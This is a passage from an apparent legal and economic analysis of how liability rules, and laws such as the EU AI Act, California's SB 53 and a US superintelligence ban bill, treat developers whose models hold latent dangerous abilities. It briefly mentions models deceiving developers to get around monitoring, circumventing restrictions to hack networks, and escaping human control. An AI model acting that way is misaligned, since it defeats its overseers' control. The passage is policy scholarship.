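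A proper system for testing models would have to include more than one good test. A court would ask whether the developer used several methods, repeated its runs, set its thresholds in advance and got the results to someone with the power to act. Even an impressive written policy would do little to show that the system was proper if staff routinely skipped the expert tests to meet launch dates.

What is reasonable depends on the model. A company that trains one of the world's most capable models should pay for outside experts, but a university group that adapts a small model to classify birdsong might only have to check what is publicly known about the model it started from.

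The duty of care lasts as long as possession does, which is for as long as the developer keeps the weights. A recklessness rule would penalise the careful developer for ignoring a new technique only if the developer had read about it. Due diligence would also require the developer to watch for new techniques and test again within a sensible time, but not to anticipate a technique that the outsiders invented themselves.

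A developer that can't rule out an ability may respond with better security and filters, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. These precautions do not end possession, and the Canadian defence concerns care to avoid the violation. The developer may therefore have a weaker defence than one whose tests found no such ability and that took no precautions. The statute could fix this by counting steps that limit the danger as part of due diligence.

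Someone also has to decide what counts as good enough testing. By default, courts would decide after the event, relying on expert witnesses mostly from the same few companies and testing organisations. Courts can start from industry custom, but it can't be the final standard. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), barges sank in a storm after their tugs had set out without working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners then supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible because an entire industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same could be true of AI developers under pressure to release models quickly.

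A regulator could publish and update a list of required tests, so that developers knew in advance what they had to do. But developers might then run only those tests, while the list fell behind attackers' methods. It would be better to treat the list as a minimum and let a court consider whether a developer had reason to test further. Developers would lose some certainty, but the unaware developer could no longer defend itself by pointing out that network attacks were not on the list.

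### Paying for the damage

Much of the debate about strict liability for AI concerns civil claims, in which people who were harmed seek money. A civil court mainly decides who should bear a loss that has already happened, and it can make a blameless company pay because otherwise the loss would fall on a blameless victim. A criminal court decides whether someone deserves condemnation. Insurance can also cover compensation, but a company cannot transfer a criminal conviction to its insurer.

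The law professor Gabriel Weil made the best-known case for strict civil liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under negligence law, a victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Weil thinks this leaves too much of the risk with the public, because a developer may take every precaution a court could identify and still create serious danger. He argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. People who use explosives are already liable on this basis for the damage they cause, even if they were careful.

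Weil's second proposal addresses harms too large for any company to pay for. As an invented example, suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose no more than $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million, or 2% of the total. Even strict liability would give it little reason to worry about the other 98%. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same kind of danger, without requiring proof that the developer was malicious or reckless.

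That proposal comes close to the line between compensation and punishment, because the award would exceed the victim's loss and juries normally give punitive damages to express outrage. Weil wants developers to pay for the risks they impose on everyone, so the name "punitive damages" is misleading. A court could avoid the confusion by calling the extra sum a charge for risk and leaving blame out of its judgment.

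Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar at Yale, has analysed negligence and its alternatives in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In an earlier primer on US tort law, written for the research organisation RAND in 2024, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that developers already face considerable exposure under existing law, especially if they neglect the safety practices that leading companies follow. For latent capabilities, negligence has the advantage that other developers can learn from the judgment what the defendant should have done. Its weakness is that a victim must identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and cannot point to a test that nobody had yet invented.

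The EU's 2024 product liability directive is a compromise. It covers software and does not require a victim to prove fault, but a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the relevant time. The careful developer would rely on this defence, unless a member state has excluded it. Weil's rule would make the same developer pay, which is defensible if the loss would otherwise fall on a hospital whose network the model has shut down.

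None of these civil rules would apply to the running case, because nobody has yet used the model to damage anything. A possession offence, by contrast, can be complete on the day training ends. This appeals to a legislature that fears a disaster too large to compensate, but it leaves the prosecutor with no victim's injury to weigh against the hardship of convicting a careful company. Arguments for strict civil liability do not show that the state may punish developers who were not at fault.

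### Fairness, protection and the five developers

The table assumes a court has found that the ability was in the weights from the start. It covers the eight months before the outsiders discovered the ability.

| Developer | Strict liability | Accused may prove due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Guilty | Guilty |
| Warned | Guilty | Guilty: it cancelled the tests that reasonable care required |
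| Cursory | Guilty | Guilty, unless an afternoon of questions was all that anyone could reasonably expect for such a model |
| Careful | Guilty | Probably not guilty, if it kept up with new techniques after release |
| Unaware | Guilty | Probably guilty, since it took no care about network attacks and had formed no belief about them |

Strict liability makes the developer's beliefs irrelevant, which removes the advantage an unaware developer has under a recklessness rule. It also treats a careful developer exactly like a knowing one. A judge could reflect the difference in the sentence, but the conviction would still misrepresent what the careful developer had done. Frankfurter's answer in *Dotterweich* was to trust the good sense of prosecutors. That would give officials a lot of discretion over a handful of large, politically prominent companies, and a developer planning a new model could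 not count on how they would use it.

Supporters of strict liability can argue, as in the grenade comparison, that nobody has to build a frontier model. Licensing would be a fairer response, because it requires a decision about building the model before the danger exists and punishes no one for bad luck.

The due diligence defence acquits the careful developer with little loss of protection. It still allows the conviction of the warned and cursory developers without proof of what they were thinking, and it gives the unaware developer a reason to find out which abilities others in the field are looking for. It disadvantages small developers, who may have taken sensible care but kept poor records of it. For an offence that carries prison, it would be fairer to require the accused only to produce some evidence of care, which the prosecution would then have to disprove.

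Bringing a dangerous model under control does not require convicting anyone. In the civil actions over the two M-14 rifles, the US government could confiscate the weapons without proving that their owners were guilty of anything. A similar power over AI models would let a regulator order the careful developer to secure or delete its weights as soon as the outsiders published their results, regardless of what the developer had known during the previous eight months.

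## The mental states written into AI laws and bills

Legislators have passed few laws that resemble a possession offence for AI models. The European Union, California and New York instead require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents, and fine those that don't. A developer can comply with all of these rules while holding a dangerous model. But a bill pending in the US Congress would make holding one a crime.

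### The US bill on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493, in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The model in the running case probably meets neither definition, because it has only one dangerous skill.

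It would more likely fall under a second ban, on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and using a system only inside the company would count as deploying it. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

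The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, according to Reason. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove knowledge, which *Staples* required where Congress had not specified a mental state. If a court followed the reasoning of *International Minerals*, prosecutors would have to prove that the developer was reckless about the model's traits, but not that it was reckless about the law.

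Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum that Staples faced. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the maximum would apply "in some cases". Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, compare the penalty to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company or ending its right to do business. The summary also mentions penalties for attempts, so a developer that tried and failed to build a model with a listed trait could be guilty even though there would be no prohibited model to possess.

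It is less clear whether the precursor ban covers a latent capability. Reason and Roll Call both say it applies to systems that "display" a trait, and a model has arguably not displayed an ability that nobody has drawn out. A prosecutor would point to the word "capacity" in the first trait, since a person can have a capacity without using it. In Sanders and Casar's summary, the definition of superintelligence includes systems that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities, much as gun law covers weapons that an owner can readily convert. The precursor traits do not include this wording.

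If the ban does cover latent capabilities, the verdicts depend on how broadly a court interprets the traits. The middle column of the table assumes that the only listed trait is the ability in the running case, breaking into well-defended networks unaided. The last column uses the traits as Reason and Roll Call describe them.

| Developer | Only the ability in the running case | The listed traits |
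|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Guilty | Guilty |
| Warned | Very probably guilty | Very probably guilty |
| Cursory | Guilty if it realised that its test left a serious risk | Probably guilty if it uses the model to speed up its own research |
| Careful | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty: good tests would have shown some hacking ability, or another trait |
| Unaware | Not guilty | Possibly guilty, if it saw the model write a convincing lie |

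The careful developer does much worse in the last column because the hacking trait, as the sponsors describe it, has no minimum level of difficulty. A model that fails against a well-defended bank may still break into a neglected server, and the careful developer would have seen it do so. A mental-state requirement protects people who have a prohibited thing without realising it, so it gives little protection when the definition is so broad that almost everyone who has the thing knows it qualifies.

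### The sponsors' reasons and Reason's objection

Roll Call reported that Sanders told reporters it was "fairly insane" that the technology industry does not know where AI may go next, and warned of a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. He argued that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit that they are losing control. Casar criticized voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, saying this "is not how this works in any other industry".

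A recklessness requirement is poorly suited to Sanders's argument. He wants a ban because developers can't foresee what their models will be able to do, but a developer that failed to foresee an ability often has a defence to a charge of recklessness. The bill's licensing system addresses his concern more directly. According to Stan, the bill would pause work on systems that take 10^25 or more operations to train until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules. After that, companies building or selling advanced AI would need a charter, and they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

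If an approved model turned out to have a listed trait, the approval would help its developer under a recklessness rule, because a company whose model had passed an honest government review would not normally be disregarding an unjustifiable risk. The approval would help much less if the developer had withheld an alarming test result from the reviewers.

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that is already in use. It notes that the sponsors' own press release said current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are traits the bill lists. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. It is debatable whether that "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill also covers automating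 research, with no such qualifier.

The sponsors could reply that they mean to stop the leading companies, so the ban should cover those companies' models. That answers the objection for new development, but it is a weaker defence of a ban on possession. Such a ban would apply to existing models on the day it took effect, including capable ones that members of the public had downloaded. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. If so, it needs thresholds, such as how much faster research must become or which networks a model must be able to enter. US courts can also strike down a criminal statute that is too vague to tell people what it forbids, and "could lead to" superintelligence is clearly open to that challenge.

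Under Sanders and Casar's summary, the new agency would deal with capabilities that surface later by monitoring leading systems at every stage and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. In the running case, the agency could take charge of the developer's own copies once the outsiders published their results. The summary includes no immunity for a developer that reports a trait it has just discovered. Without immunity, the careful developer would be admitting possession of a prohibited model by reporting the trait, and would have to rely on not having been reckless earlier and on acting quickly.

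Cappelletti writes that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could ban a practice instead of a trait. This would avoid much of the problem of latent capabilities, because a company knows whether it has set its model to work designing a successor, even if it doesn't know everything the model can do.

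The British private member's bill also defines its target by capability. Pinsent Masons quotes it as describing a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would curb precursors too, with possible penalties of large fines or imprisonment. A developer could dispute for years whether a model met that definition, and could easily make an honest mistake about it.

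### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not make it a crime to possess a model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold rises as the field advances, so a model that meets it one year may fall below it two years later with the same weights.

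A developer would struggle to apply that definition to a model it had not finished testing. Article 51 therefore adds a presumption: a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a typical language model, developers estimate the total with the formula

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and the training process needs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling both figures gives 2.4 × 10^25, which is above it.

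A developer can make this calculation before training begins, because it has to reserve the processors in advance. Article 52 therefore requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will meet it. A regulator can check the figure against purchasing and computing records without having to find out what the engineers believed about the model's abilities.

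The European presumption differs from those in drug law because it is about the model, whereas the Hong Kong ordinance in *Lee Sik Cheung* presumed what a person knew. The European presumption does not affect whether the developer counts as having known anything, and it leads to a set of duties instead of a conviction.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by presenting well-supported arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden is on the developer, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class. The careful developer's clean hacking tests would not be enough, because a model can be weak at attacking networks and still match the most advanced models in other ways. A company that had used the computing power on a failed design would have a better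 case.

Models below the threshold can qualify too. The Commission can designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. If outsiders later showed that a smaller model was as capable as the best ones, the Commission could apply the stricter rules to it from then on, without accusing its developer of anything.

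### Fines for failing to look

Once a model is in the class, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to demonstrate compliance. Its signatories commit to keeping the risk of under-elicitation low and to matching the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage.

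The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they "intentionally or negligently" break these rules. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these fines.

Suppose that all five developers trained their models with more than 10^25 operations and released them in the EU. The unaware developer would escape conviction under *Staples* and under a recklessness rule, but it could now be liable because it tested only writing and arithmetic and so negligently failed to evaluate its model. The cursory developer is in the same position. The warned developer deliberately cancelled the tests that the state of the art required. The knowing developer may have seen enough to satisfy any test of knowledge, but the simplest charge against it would be that its official evaluation used weaker tools than it had available. The careful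 developer has done what the Act requires, and the outsiders' discovery does not change that.

Each fine would be for poor testing, not for having the model, so no one would need to decide whether the ability was in the weights all along. That question caused much of the difficulty in comparing models with drugs and guns. The developer that did only cursory testing would have broken the rules even if its model turned out to be harmless.

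If a model below the compute threshold has high-impact capabilities that nobody has noticed, the two-week notification period may run out before the developer learns that it started. But the Commission could not fine a developer that had tested properly and had no reason to know, because fines require intention or negligence.

The duty to assess risks continues after release. Under the code of practice, a signatory must update its safety report to the Commission's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The outsiders' results would clearly be such grounds. A new technique that worked on several similar models might be too, even if the developer had not yet tried it on its own model.

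The outsiders would probably not have these duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning that reveals a hidden ability can use a tiny fraction of that amount.

### Reporting in California and New York

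California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law lets companies choose their own tests, but a company that skips a test it promised in its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

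Under the statute, a published safety policy can therefore create a duty to test for these companies. If the warned developer's framework promised an expert evaluation, cancelling the evaluation would violate the statute, whatever the developer believed about the result.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception would have protected the careful developer if it had announced that its tests found no ability to break into well-defended networks. The cursory developer might have said the same in good faith, but relying on an afternoon of questions was hardly reasonable. The knowing developer could not have said it in good faith.

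The rules on incidents are less useful for an ability that nobody has yet misused. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

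Only the last can occur before anyone is hurt. When the outsiders in the running case show that the model can break into a test network, the developer has no incident to report. It may have to reassess the model under its own framework, but California would not automatically receive a warning.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments she negotiated brought it closer to SB 53, but its deadline is shorter. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The table compares the deadlines in the three laws and the European code.

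| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model with high-impact capabilities | Two weeks | When the model qualifies, or the developer learns that it will |
| EU code of practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | When the developer becomes aware of its involvement |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident, or the danger |
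| RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The New York entry is based on the governor's announcement. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have started the 72 hours when a developer learned facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. That wording works better when a company's staff know alarming facts but nobody draws the conclusion. If the 72 hours start only when the company determines that an incident has occurred, a slow investigation delays the report.

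All of these deadlines also depend on whose awareness counts as the company's. One team's findings may not reach another team's leaders, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. SB 53 partly reduces this problem by requiring large developers to give employees who assess safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and to pass those concerns to officers and directors at least quarterly. A junior tester's warning would then reach the people whose knowledge matters most under the English rule.

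The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Cunningham, 2026), an Illinois bill, would use a mental state to limit liability instead of creating it. The developer of a frontier model would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report or agreed to follow the EU's safety requirements. A careful developer would deserve this protection, but a developer that never noticed the risk could also claim it by publishing the documents. If its model then shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would have to bear the loss. Requiring developers to follow their protocols, as California does, would make the arrangement fairer.

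### What SB 1047 said about hidden abilities

SB 1047, an earlier California bill, dealt with latent capabilities more directly than any of these laws. It would have placed obligations on developers of "covered models" and on the cloud companies that supplied computing power for training, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version in September 2024.

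The version that Senator Scott Wiener introduced that February defined "hazardous capability" in a way that closely fits the running case. The definition included a capability that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. Before training, a developer had to consider whether it could reasonably exclude such a capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the other duties.

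The bill would also have treated a developer as compliant if it wrongly but in good faith concluded that its model was safe, reported the error within 30 days of completing training, and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The 30 days started too early for latent capabilities. The careful developer learned of its error eight months after publishing the weights, so it would have lost the protection before it knew of any error. Starting the 30 days when the developer discovered the error would have corrected this.

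Later amendments removed the definition and the exemption. The bill that reached Newsom required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a more familiar standard that is closer to ordinary negligence. But the bill was now less explicit that developers were responsible for abilities outsiders could draw out.

### Capability, compute or company

A law that depends on an observed capability targets the danger most accurately, because it exempts harmless models, however large, and covers small models that can do serious damage. But the law applies only once someone observes the capability, so a developer that is the only one looking has a great deal of control over when its duties begin. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938 (text reproduced on congress.wiki), would have the federal government do some of this observation, through a programme to evaluate advanced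 systems and collect data on whether they might escape human control. Developers would also learn from the results what their models could do, which would make later claims of ignorance harder to believe.

Training compute is easier to measure than the cost of eliciting an ability, and it does not change after release when someone publishes a better scaffold, so a developer can know on the first day of training which rules apply. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, called distillation, which transfers much of the ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's 2025 bill tried to cover some distilled models for this reason. Fine-tuning is another gap. *Feyospace-v1*, the work of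 a team of seven, showed that it can improve existing models' hacking scores.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a third option in their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would regulate the largest AI developers as companies, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Banking regulators similarly supervise a whole bank instead of approving each loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many risks arise from how a company trains, secures and uses its models internally, and that a threshold tied to a single model's compute can miss these activities or quickly become outdated.

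An important advantage of this approach for latent capabilities is that a large company's duties would cover every model it holds, including a small one that nobody thought worth testing and an old one in a backup. The company could not avoid these duties by claiming that a particular model had seemed unremarkable. SB 53 already partly takes this approach by combining a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

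But a trigger based on the company can miss others who hold a dangerous model. Once the developer in the running case has published its weights, a small group can download them and draw out the ability without spending enough to qualify. A start-up that distils a dangerous model from a larger one would not qualify either. A legislature could still apply a possession offence to these people, with a requirement of knowledge or recklessness. That would be easier to justify for the group that drew out the ability, because it knows what it has, than for the thousands of others who downloaded the same weights for ordinary tasks such as writing emails.

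## How each liability rule changes the incentive to test

A knowledge requirement may give developers a reason not to test, because any test could give them the knowledge needed to convict them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for accidents and ordinary products, and have found that some liability rules reward ignorance.

### Shavell's model

The legal economist Steven Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, modelled a company that doesn't know whether its activity is dangerous. The company can pay to find out before deciding how much to spend on precautions. He assumed that the company cares only about its average costs and has no insurance, and that the courts make no mistakes.

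Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so it investigates whenever the information is worth more than it costs, and then takes the right precautions. Under negligence, a court must decide what an uninformed company should have done. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) distinguishes four ways of deciding this. The last column gives Shavell's results.

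| Version of negligence | How the court judges a company that did not investigate | Amount of investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | It is negligent for not investigating, whatever precautions it took | Right |
| Conditional | By the precautions of a company that had investigated as far as was worthwhile | Right |
| Unconditional | By the precautions of a company that knew the truth, even if finding out cost too much | Too much |
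| Actual-information | By the precautions that made sense given what it knew | Too little |

The due diligence defence resembles the complete and conditional versions, because a developer has to show that it tested as well as it reasonably could. A knowledge requirement is closest to the actual-information version.

### What ignorance saves

In this example with invented figures, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model can break into well-defended networks. If the model has this ability and the developer does nothing, the model will cause $500 million of harm on average. A $5 million test always detects the ability, and the developer can then prevent all the harm by spending $100 million on retraining and restricting the model.

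Under strict liability for harm, not testing costs the developer an average of 0.1 × $500 million, or $50 million. Testing costs $5 million plus a 10% chance of having to spend $100 million, for an average of $15 million. The developer will test, which is also the better choice for society.

Now suppose the developer is liable only if it knew about the ability and did nothing. Testing still costs $15 million, because after a bad result the developer would rather spend $100 million than owe $500 million. Not testing costs the developer nothing, so it saves $15 million by staying ignorant and leaves the public with an expected loss of $50 million.

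Actual-information negligence has the same effect here. If a developer knows only that there is a 10% chance the model has the ability, the $100 million precautions cost more than the $50 million expected loss they would avoid. A court would therefore find it reasonable to take no precautions, and would not consider whether the developer should have run the $5 million test that would have changed the calculation.

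The unconditional version can make a developer test too much. Suppose the test cost $35 million and the $100 million of precautions still left $100 million of harm. Testing would then cost society $35 million plus 0.1 × $200 million, or $55 million, which is more than the $50 million cost of doing nothing. But a developer that tested and took precautions would not be negligent, so it would not pay for the remaining harm. Its own cost would be $45 million, so it would test even though doing nothing would cost society less.

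A penalty for failing to test can correct the knowledge rule's incentive not to test. In the original example, the expected penalty must exceed $15 million. If regulators catch only one offender in four, the penalty itself must exceed $60 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small to persuade a developer that considers only this calculation. The European maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is large enough for a big company, since a company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined $300 million.

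### Weak tests and developers that cannot pay

Real tests miss some abilities. If a test detects the ability with probability d, it saves a strictly liable developer an average of

0.1 × d × ($500 million − $100 million) = $40 million × d,

before the price of the test. A $5 million test is therefore worth running if it detects the ability more than 12.5% of the time. With a detection rate of 60%, the developer's total expected cost is $31 million. If it follows a clean result with another $5 million test that catches 90% of what the first one missed, the total falls to about $21 million. A third test as good as the second would cost more than it saved. Strict liability thus gives the developer a reason to stop at about the right point, without a court having to work out where that is.

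A knowledge rule combined with a simple duty to test has a worse effect. The developer's expected cost is the price of the test plus 0.1 × d × $100 million, so a better test adds to that cost because it is more likely to find something. The perfect test has an expected cost of $15 million, while an afternoon of questions that is priced at $50,000 and detects the ability 10% of the time has an expected cost of $1.05 million. The law would push developers toward cursory tests unless it also set a minimum standard.

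Strict liability also gives too little incentive to test if, as in Weil's argument for punitive damages, the harm exceeds what the developer can pay. A start-up worth $120 million that doesn't test would pay at most $12 million in damages on average, which is less than the $15 million cost of testing. In this example, only a developer worth more than $150 million has a reason to test. The incentive is also too weak if victims cannot trace the harm. Even a rich developer saves money by not testing if victims successfully sue less than 30% of the time. This is a serious obstacle for network attacks, since the victim may never find out which model the attacker used.

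Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analysed both weaknesses of liability, and also assumed that regulators know too little about each company's risks. He concluded that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together. For AI, that would mean requiring a minimum set of tests and also holding developers liable for harm, which would give them a reason to test beyond the minimum.

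Insurance can also discourage companies from investigating their own risk. Bajtelsmit and Thistle consider companies that dislike risk and can buy full insurance at a fair price. Before investigating, such a company pays a premium based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may learn that it is one of the dangerous ones and face higher costs. It will prefer not to know if its aversion to that risk outweighs the expected savings. In the example, testing saves $35 million on average, so the developer would have to be extremely risk-averse to refuse. The effect is more likely to matter when testing saves little.

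An insurer can design its policy to remove this effect. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's version, every company pays the same premium, and any company that investigates and finds a danger gets a rebate for its extra precautions. Their analysis does not apply to penalties that nobody can insure against, such as a prison sentence.

### When possession itself is the offence

These results for strict liability assume that a company pays when it causes harm. A strict possession offence punishes the company for having the model, even if nobody is hurt, and this can reverse the incentive to test.

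Suppose the penalty for possession is a $500 million fine and outsiders have a 20% chance of discovering the ability if it exists. With a 10% chance that the model has the ability, a developer that doesn't test faces an expected fine of 0.1 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $10 million. Testing still costs $15 million, and a bad result would prove that the developer had been committing the offence since training ended. A larger fine would not fully fix the weak incentive to test, because it would also make that proof more damaging to the developer.

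The developer needs to benefit in some way from discovering the ability. A statute could give it a fixed number of days to report the ability and secure or delete the weights, with no liability for the period before it knew. The statute could deny this protection to developers that had not tested properly.

Some tests also create a new prohibited item. To find out what a determined attacker could achieve, testers may fine-tune a model until it can break into networks. The fine-tuned copy may be unlawful even if the original weights were lawful. A possession offence without an exemption for testing would therefore discourage the most informative tests.

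### Compulsory disclosure

Requiring companies to publish their test results can lead them to run fewer tests. The classic analysis is *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), a discussion paper published in a later version in 1985. In the model, a seller decides whether to test its product, and buyers can't tell whether it has.

Suppose customers would pay $300 million for a model that tests show to be safe and $100 million for one that tests show to be dangerous. If the chance of danger is 10%, they would pay $280 million for a model they believe nobody has tested. When the law requires the developer to publish any test result, customers take its silence to mean that it has not tested. Testing would bring in the same $280 million on average but cost $5 million, so the developer does better by not testing.

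If disclosure is voluntary, the developer can test, publish a good result and hide a bad one. Customers understand this, so they eventually treat silence as bad news and offer a silent developer only $100 million. Every developer then has to test and publish to avoid this suspicion. The freedom to hide bad results leads to more testing and, in this simple case, to full disclosure.

Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, similarly concluded that companies investigate risks more when disclosure is voluntary, both under negligence and where they have no liability. But mandatory disclosure makes better use of what they have already learned, so either rule may be better overall. Under strict liability the choice of rule makes no difference, because a company that pays for all the harm gains nothing by hiding the risk.

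Developers can test too much. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information. In the example with customers, each developer spends $5 million on a test that changes only the price, which would be wasteful if nobody could use the result to make the model safer. For a dangerous capability, the result is valuable mainly because the developer can act on it.

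The argument for voluntary disclosure also depends on customers caring about the risk. A company buying a programming assistant may not mind that the model could attack other people's networks, so it may not penalize a developer for failing to disclose this. A legislature can avoid the problem by requiring both testing and disclosure, as the European rules largely do for the most capable models. The worst combination is to require developers to report what they find without requiring them to test.

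### Choosing ignorance about chemicals

American chemical law came close to that combination for decades. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk. The Act imposed no general duty to test, and the EPA usually had to go through a slow rule-making process before it could require tests. In 2016, Congress let the agency order tests directly.

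The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that injury law gave manufacturers a further reason not to test their products. People who fall ill must prove that the chemical caused their illness, which usually takes scientific research. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, but if it does none, the victims may have no case. Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had failed to do basic safety tests.

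This is a problem under strict liability as well as negligence, because victims still have to prove that the company's product harmed them. Shavell's model avoids it by assuming that courts make no mistakes.

In 1998 the EPA looked for basic toxicity data on the roughly 3,000 chemicals that US companies made or imported in the largest volumes. It found no public data for 43% of them and a full set for only 7%. The figures fit Wagner's argument but do not prove it, since companies may have skipped tests just to save money or kept some results private.

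The best-known case under section 8(e) involved a company that did investigate. DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists in the body, to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. According to the EPA, DuPont learned from blood samples in 1981 that at least one pregnant worker had passed PFOA to her fetus. The agency also accused DuPont of failing to report that the chemical had reached public drinking water. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting to breaking the law. The EPA called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, but the $16.5 million total equaled about six hours of the company's sales.

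DuPont resembles the knowing developer more than the unaware one. Section 8(e) penalised the company for hiding what it had learned from blood samples. If it had never taken the samples, it would have had no results to report. A competitor that had avoided learning anything would likewise have broken no rule.

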